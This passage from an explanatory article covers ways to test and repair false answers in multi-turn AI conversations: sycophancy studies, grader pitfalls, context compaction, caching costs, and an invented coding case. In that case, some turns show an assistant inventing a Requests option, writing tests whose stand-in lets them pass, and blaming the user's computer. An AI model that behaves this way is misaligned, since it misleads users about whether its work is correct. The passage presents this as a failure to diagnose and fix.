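A trade-off between keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones is common, but retraining can also improve both, though not reliably. Ma and colleagues trained each model both to resist pressure and to accept evidence, and both abilities improved in 9 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Training for resistance alone had mixed effects even within one model. On a dataset about little-known people and things, the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B gave up right answers fell by 41.9 points, and the rate at which it corrected wrong ones after reading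 evidence rose by 9.6 points. On a fact-checking dataset, the first rate fell by 32.9 points, but the second also fell, by 53.7 points.

Discarding low-confidence changes won't remove the damage either. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models that switched from a right answer to a wrong one gave the wrong answer an average probability of 0.92, and simple confidence filters did not reliably separate harmful changes from beneficial ones.

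### The conversations a test needs

The tester must know the right answers, even though the operator won't know them later. The test must also include conversations with nothing to repair.

| Starting conversation | What the repair should do | What this case can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The model made a false claim unprompted and repeated it | Bring the right answer | A repair that fails when the model lacks the fact |
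| The model knew the answer but accepted a user's falsehood | Bring back the right answer | A repair that leaves the user's claim in place |
| The model gave a right answer that nobody disputed | Leave the answer alone | An instruction that creates needless doubt |
| The model kept a right answer after a false objection | Leave the answer alone | An instruction that gives the objection a second chance |
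| The model accepted a valid correction with evidence | Keep the corrected answer | A cut that deletes the evidence |

The first two cases need separate scores. Tsui measured a blind spot that models have for their own errors, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and Chiang, 2026) also takes it as a starting point. Because of this blind spot, a test made up only of user-planted falsehoods could overstate how well a repair works on ordinary hallucinations.

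The valid corrections should come with evidence, because without it people disagree about what counts as a good change. Shapira and colleagues would judge a change by the support the model had at the time, not by whether the new answer turned out to be true. By that standard, accepting "It was 1890" from an anonymous user may be a mistake even though 1890 is correct, while the accuracy formula counts it as a repair. If the user quotes the guidebook, the change is good by both standards.

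The test gives $r$ and $b$, but its own share of wrong answers is useless as $w$, because the tester deliberately collected so many errors. The operator has to estimate $w$ from a random sample of real conversations and check those answers against outside sources. The same sample shows how much weight each kind of conversation should have. Suppose, in another invented example, that 90% of right answers are undisputed and a reset breaks 2% of them, while 10% depend on a valid correction and the reset breaks 80% of those. Then

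$$b = 0.90 \times 0.02 + 0.10 \times 0.80 = 0.098$$

Most of the damage comes from a small group of conversations that a test without valid corrections would miss.

### Running the comparison

The tester saves each conversation at the point where the repair would begin and makes a copy for each version of the treatment, or arm. One arm gets no repair, one gets a neutral message, and the others get the repairs.

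The neutral message matters because capable models may correct themselves after almost any message. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), strong models playing students with a misconception switched to the right answer even when the feedback addressed a different misconception. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 84.9% of cases after a user said only that its answer was wrong, but also in 81.7% with no feedback, so most of that success can't be credited to the feedback.

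Every arm should end with the same question in the same words. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compared users who stated an opinion with users who disputed the model's answer. When the models had to restate their answers openly, their rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated. The rankings were more similar with a yes-or-no question, but pressure also pushed the answers toward "no". Differently worded final prompts also made Dutta and colleagues' first results hard to interpret.

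An instruction to disregard the earlier answer can go in its own message before the final question, with a neutral message in the same position in the other arms. The final question must name the bridge, since one arm may have no history, and it must leave out 1882. A wrong answer in the prompt can do harm even without a speaker. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, one wrong answer with no source moved the model in 91.6% of cases, compared with 51.3% when one named speaker gave it.

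The tester should also avoid asking for a confidence score in the same conversation. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) found in *Vulnerability of LLMs’ Stated Belief?* that such requests made models give up their answers sooner under persuasion.

To check for reversals, each copy then continues as in Dutta and colleagues' test, with a few unrelated exchanges followed by a reworded version of the question, such as "In what year did trains start using the Forth Bridge?" The controls need this later question too, because a harder wording can cause errors unrelated to the repair.

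### Abstentions and sample size

Abstentions need to be counted separately because a single accuracy figure can hide a drop in false answers. Suppose we apply the hypothetical repair to 100 answers, 10 of them wrong. It corrects 4 of the wrong answers, turns 5 into abstentions and leaves 1 unchanged. Of the 90 right answers, it turns 7 into abstentions and 2 into errors. Accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, but the number of false answers falls from 10 to 3. An operator of a medical product might accept that trade-off, but the author of a school display, who needs a date, might not.

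Small tests leave the break-even share very uncertain. With 100 wrong and 100 right starting answers, the invented rates of 0.40 and 0.10 have standard errors of about 0.05 and 0.03. The break-even share of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.30. Most of this uncertainty comes from $b$, so adding right starting answers to the test narrows the range faster than adding wrong ones. Rewordings of one question don't count as independent cases. The 600 items in SycoBench-600, for example, come from 272 question stems.

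### Graders that mislead

A grader that accepts only the exact reference answer can make a harmless repair look harmful. Dutta and colleagues' grader marked some correct answers wrong because the model had written a full sentence. If a repair makes replies longer and the grader rejects 5 in every 100 right answers for that reason, a true $b$ of 0.05 becomes a measured 0.10. With $r$ near 0.40, the apparent break-even share rises from 11% to 20%.

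A loose grader makes the opposite mistake and accepts wrong answers. A program that searches for "1890" would mark "The bridge opened in 1882, and 1890 was the year of the widening" correct because it contains the right date. Hussain and Nielbo compared this kind of search with a judge model on more than 90,000 answers that models gave without peers. The two methods agreed 98.6% of the time, and nearly all the disagreements came from replies that mentioned the right answer without giving it as their own. Such replies are probably much more common after a dispute, when both dates are in the model's context.

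A judge model can read the whole sentence, but it may be swayed by the same influences as the model it grades. Qu and colleagues cite earlier work in which majority votes and source labels shifted judge models' verdicts. The Forth Bridge conversation contains several confident statements about 1882 and an explanation for 1890, so a judge that reads it might mark the false date as correct. The judge might also rate the unrepaired reply higher because that reply agrees with the rest of the transcript. This would bias the comparison against truncation in particular, since only the truncated arm lacks the false statements.

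The judge should receive only the final question, the reference answer from an outside source and the model's reply, with no sign of which arm the reply came from. It should label the reply as correct, a repeat of the original false answer, a different error, or an abstention. A person can then check a random sample from each arm, along with every case where the judge and a text search disagree.

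## Applying the repair in a deployed product

Most chat and coding products can already shorten a conversation when the user asks or when the text gets too long. The automatic features count tokens and don't check facts, so a person or a separate detector still has to find the error.

### Controls in current products

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, has three commands that change the conversation history. `/clear` empties it, `/compact` replaces it with a summary, and `/rewind` goes back to an earlier turn and drops everything after it. Bob, IBM's coding assistant, has a "+ (New task)" button that starts an empty conversation.

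Replacing the history with a summary, which vendors call compaction, can also happen automatically. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a version for developers that runs by default when the conversation reaches 100,000 tokens and leaves a summary of two or three thousand. The default prompt instructs the model to list the task, the work so far, discoveries, next steps and the user's preferences. If the model has been relying on a false claim for several turns, it may well list that claim as a discovery. OpenAI lets developers choose the threshold, but its software returns the compacted history encrypted, so an operator can't read it to check whether an error survived.

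Anthropic also lets developers clear old tool results, such as the contents of files and web pages. By default, clearing starts once the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. It replaces the results with placeholders, oldest first, and keeps the last three tool uses. This saves space, but it can make a false answer harder to correct, because it deletes the documentation the model looked up and keeps what the model said about it. Developers can exempt particular tools from clearing, and a documentation search is worth exempting.

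A separate setting clears the reasoning that a model wrote before its earlier replies. This might help correct a false answer already in the conversation, since Ni found that corrections worked better when the context included the model's wrong answer without the reasoning. But the false reply stays in the context, and Ni's experiment used ordinary written reasoning on a different model.

### Vendor advice to start again

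Two vendors of coding assistants advise users not to rely on corrective prompts. IBM's *Context poisoning* warns that such a prompt may hide the problem for one or two exchanges before it returns, and calls starting a new task "the reliable fix". Roo Code's *Context Poisoning* says a "wake-up prompt" does not help, comparing it to a warning label on a leaking pipe, and tells users to treat the session as disposable.

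This practical advice doesn't come from a controlled test. Neither guide reports how many sessions the vendor examined, which models it used, or how often a correction lasted. The two guides also list nearly the same symptoms and causes in similar words, so they probably shouldn't count as independent observations. They attribute the problem to false text remaining in the history, which agrees with Shnaidman's results. But they reject corrective prompts outright, which goes too far for the stronger models in Dutta and colleagues' tests, since most of those models recovered with the false history still in place.

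Besides false statements, both guides cover misused tools, stray control characters in pasted logs, and outdated comments in code. A restart may be the best general advice for a user who can't tell which of these caused the trouble. IBM's guide is less consistent about compaction. It first says that bad data stays until the user resets or compacts, but then lists compaction as one cause of the problem, because a summary can drop useful detail and leave the bad data more prominent.

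In February 2023, shortly after Microsoft launched a chat version of its Bing search engine, it limited all users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. It said that very long sessions could confuse the model. After the fifth exchange, the user had to start a new topic with an empty context. Microsoft raised the limits to six and 60 within days and continued to relax them over the following months. A session limit reduces the number of later answers that a false answer can affect, but it also ends conversations that contain no error. Five exchanges are also enough for an error to appear and affect later answers, since the invented widening of the Forth Bridge appeared in the third.

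### Reminders on a schedule

An operator can also leave the history alone and insert reminders at regular intervals, before anyone has noticed an error. Liu, Zheng and colleagues, in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, presented a small test of this at a 2026 workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference. (The conference site lists the same abstract under a second title, *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, so the two entries describe one study.)

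For a stress test, the researchers wrote nine synthetic personas and ran a 12-turn conversation with each under three policies. The first added grounding prompts periodically, the second framed the model's role around safety once, and the third did nothing. They then removed the added prompts, the system messages and the model's reasoning from the 27 conversations, because these could have revealed which policy was in use. Two GPT models scored each conversation from −1 to 4 for how far the assistant confirmed unsupported beliefs.

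Periodic grounding lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% interval 0.32 to 0.73). Liu and colleagues tested this by reversing the signs of the per-persona differences in every possible combination. Nine differences give $2^9 = 512$ combinations, and the reported $p$ of 0.0078 is 4/512, so four combinations were at least as extreme as the observed result.

Grounding scored only 0.03 points higher than the one-time framing, with an interval from 0.18 points lower to 0.20 points higher. The pilot therefore gives no reason to think that repeating the reminder does more than framing the role once, but with nine personas it could easily have missed a small benefit.

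The masking was also incomplete. A simple classifier identified the policy from the assistant's remaining text in 15 of 27 cases (55.6%), when chance would give nine. The judges may have picked up the same differences in style. The choice of measure is a bigger limitation for hallucination repair. A lower score means that the assistant confirmed fewer unsupported beliefs, but it doesn't measure whether the assistant gave correct answers, withdrew its own false ones, or accepted valid corrections. An operator would still need to run the matched test of repaired and damaged answers before using scheduled reminders to repair hallucinations.

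### Losing the cache

A reminder or correction at the end of a conversation has a practical advantage over an edit because it leaves the earlier text unchanged. With prompt caching, providers save the internal states computed for the beginning of a prompt and charge much less to reuse them. Reuse requires an exact match from the first token onward, so changing one word in turn 3 forces the provider to process everything from that word onward again.

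Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gave these prices in November 2026, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Ordinary input | Write to cache (5 minutes) | Read from cache | Output | Write price ÷ read price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.10 | 10.00 | 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, up to 100,000 tokens | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 12.5 |

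If $m$ tokens follow the edited passage, and $c_w$ and $c_r$ are the prices per token to write to the cache and read from it, the edit adds

$$m\,(c_w - c_r)$$

to the cost of the next request. With 40,000 tokens after the edit, that is 19.2 cents on Claude Opus 5.5. One user would hardly notice, but an operator whose software edits 10,000 such conversations a day would pay an extra $1,920 daily.

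OpenAI charges 1.25 times the ordinary input price to write to the cache on GPT-5.6 and later models. Reading from it costs a tenth of the ordinary price on most of these models and a twentieth on a few newer ones. Cache entries last at least 30 minutes, compared with five at Anthropic's standard rate, and both companies sell a longer lifetime at a higher write price. Anthropic counts the five minutes from the start of a request, so if the model takes four minutes to reply, the user has about one minute to respond. If the user spends ten minutes reading documentation first, the model will probably have to process the whole history again, whether or not the user has edited it.

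The cost is smaller for short chats. OpenAI doesn't cache prompts below 1,024 tokens on these models, and the entire Forth Bridge conversation had 1,075. The cost matters mainly for coding assistants and other products that put long documents, tool definitions and instructions into every request.

An edit can also delay the next reply. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, caching can reduce the time to the first token by up to 80%, but a prompt that no longer matches the cache doesn't get that speedup. Compaction takes extra time because the model has to write the summary. Anthropic notes that `/compact` costs the most when someone returns to an old session, since the cache has expired and the model must reread the full history to summarise it.

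`/rewind` avoids most of this because it returns the conversation to an earlier turn, so the cached states still match the remaining text. When compaction is due anyway, an operator can save money by making the repair at the same time, because compaction already breaks much of the cache. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* recommends switching models at compaction for the same reason.

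### Different text on the screen

Anthropic's context editing runs on its servers just before the model reads the prompt, and the product keeps the original transcript. Users can therefore scroll up to a document that is no longer in the model's context. If a user then writes "use the figure from that table", the model may ask for the table or guess the figure.

A reset can cause the opposite problem, because the old false answer is still on the screen and the user can copy it into the next message without realising that this puts it back in the context. A product can reduce both problems by drawing a line where the model's history begins and showing the summary or note that replaced the earlier messages. Anthropic's software reports how many tool results it cleared and how many tokens they contained, which gives developers some of the information they need for this marker. OpenAI's compaction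 is encrypted, so developers can mark where it happened but can't show the compacted content.

### Errors saved outside the conversation

Starting a new task in Bob keeps the user's rules and project files. The user usually wants this, but an error in those files will enter the new conversation when Bob reads them. Claude Code keeps similar standing instructions in CLAUDE.md. It loads the main copy at the start of a session and again after `/clear` or `/compact`, so a false statement in that copy survives both commands.

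The user has to correct the file first and then clear, compact or restart the session. Until then, Claude Code keeps the version it loaded, so the old instruction stays in the model's context even after the user has fixed it on disk.

Anthropic also offers developers a memory tool, which lets the model save information to files before the software clears old tool results. Like a summary, such a file can present a guess as fact. Memory features in chat products create the same risk, so a search for the false claim before a reset should include saved memories and instruction files as well as attached documents.

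### An invented case: an option that does not exist

The following conversation and its token counts are invented, but Requests, a Python library for downloading data from the web, is real. A user is building a script with a coding assistant.

| Turn | User's message | Assistant's work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request for a script that downloads rainfall files for 40 stations into one CSV table, using no extra packages beyond Requests | A first version that works |
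| 2 | A sample file | Code that turns the missing-value mark, −999, into a blank; the user checks the result |
| 3 | Request to try again when the server replies "503", meaning that it is temporarily unavailable | `retries=3` added to `requests.get`, which has no such option |
| 4 | Request for a settings file | A settings file that includes `retries` |
| 5 | Request for tests | Tests that use a stand-in for `requests.get`; the stand-in accepts any option, so they pass |
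| 6 | News that station 17 has closed | Station 17 removed, and a user guide that explains `retries` |
| 7 | An error message about an unexpected argument, `retries` | Advice to upgrade an outdated copy of Requests |
| 8 | The same error after the upgrade | Advice to look for a second copy of the library |

The repeated error in turn 8 triggers a repair. The assistant has twice blamed the user's computer instead of questioning the option. The passing tests don't show that the assistant was right, because they never called the real library. IBM advises users to trust runnable checks over comments when the two disagree, but a check that the assistant wrote can contain the same mistake.

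The user therefore opens the Requests documentation, which shows that `requests.get` has a `timeout` option but no `retries` option. Retries are set through `HTTPAdapter`, whose `max_retries` setting accepts either a number or a `Retry` object from urllib3, a package that Requests already installs. A number covers only failed connections, so retrying after a 503 reply requires a `Retry` object. The user also asks the question in several empty chats, and the model describes the adapter correctly in each. This suggests that the original conversation caused the error.

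Next, the user restores the script from the end of turn 2 and deletes the settings file, the tests and the guide, all of which contain the invented option. Then they write a hand-over note:

> The task is to write a Python script that downloads daily rainfall files for 39 stations into one CSV table, using only Requests and the packages it installs. Station 17 has closed and needs to be removed from the list. The current script, `download.py`, works but does not retry. It turns −999 into a blank, which matches the sample file. As verified in the Requests documentation, `HTTPAdapter` controls retries, and retrying after a 503 reply requires passing a urllib3 `Retry` object as `max_retries`. The next steps are to allow three retries after a 503 reply, put that number in a settings file, and test the script against a local server that returns 503 twice and then succeeds. The last step is to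 write a user guide.

The note keeps the requirement from turn 1, the checked result from turn 2 and the station closure from turn 6. Returning to turn 2 alone would lose the closure. The note roughly follows the outline in Anthropic's default summary prompt but deliberately leaves out the failed approaches that outline includes. Listing them normally stops a model from repeating them, but here it would put the invented option back into the context. Users write the note themselves because the assistant in the old conversation might still describe the option as real.

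The user pastes the note and the relevant documentation into a new task, and the assistant writes code with the adapter. After a few exchanges about the settings file, the user asks, without mentioning the false option, "What happens if a station's server returns 503, and which documented setting controls that?" The test with the local server then shows whether the script retries. The repair has worked if the assistant gives the adapter again and the script succeeds on the third attempt.

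To compare costs, suppose the instructions and tool definitions take 15,000 tokens, turns 1 and 2 take 5,000, and turns 3 to 8 take 40,000. The correction and the hand-over note are each 500 tokens long, including the documentation passage. A restart also requires rereading the script and sample file, which adds 4,000 tokens. The table shows the cost of one request at Claude Opus 5.5 prices. It assumes that the product sets a cache breakpoint at the end of the instructions, so that a new task can reuse them.

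| Repair | Read from cache | Written to cache | Reply | Cost in cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a correction | 60,000 | 500 | 2,000 | 5.45 |
| Add a correction, cache expired | 0 | 60,500 | 2,000 | 34.25 |
| Edit turn 3, then add the correction | 20,000 | 40,500 | 2,000 | 24.65 |
| Go back to turn 2 and add the note | 20,000 | 500 | 3,000 | 6.65 |
| Restart with the note | 15,000 | 4,500 | 3,000 | 8.55 |
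| Restart with the note, cache expired | 0 | 19,500 | 3,000 | 15.75 |

With a live cache, adding a correction is the cheapest first step, at 3.1 cents less than a restart. But each later request in the old conversation reads about 40,000 more tokens than it would after a restart, which adds 0.8 cents, so the restart is cheaper in total after four more requests. A coding assistant can send that many in one turn as it reads files and runs tests. A correction that fails wastes 5.45 cents, more than the 3.1 cents it was meant to save.

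If the user spent more than five minutes on the documentation, the restart costs less than half as much as the correction, starting with the first request. Editing only turn 3 is a poor choice at these prices, and it leaves the false statements in turns 4 to 8. Editing those too would add little to the cost, since the provider has to reprocess all the text after turn 3 anyway. Anthropic also warns that on its newest models, a developer's edits to earlier turns can invalidate the saved reasoning in every later reply.

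Going back to turn 2 is the best choice where the product allows it. It costs little more than the correction and removes every false statement about the option. These sums are all small compared with the value of the user's time. By turn 8, this user has already lost two turns to the error and upgraded unnecessarily because of it.

### When to use an outside source

The restart could not have helped if the fresh chats had also got the retry option wrong. Another restart is unlikely to help if an error returns even though the note and files are clean. In either case, the operator should stop rewording prompts and give the model documentation, a search result or the results of a test on the real software.

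For questions about new software, the user should consult an outside source from the start. A model can't have learned about an option that developers added after its training ended, and it may confidently describe an older version. The user should check the documentation for their installed version, because a page about another version can introduce a new error while appearing to confirm the answer.

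Some answers need outside confirmation even if every fresh chat agrees, because an error could do too much harm. Examples are a drug dose, a legal deadline, a payment, and a command that deletes files. An operator can have the product block the action until the software finds a suitable source or a qualified person approves it. If neither is available, the product should leave the claim unconfirmed and not carry out the action.
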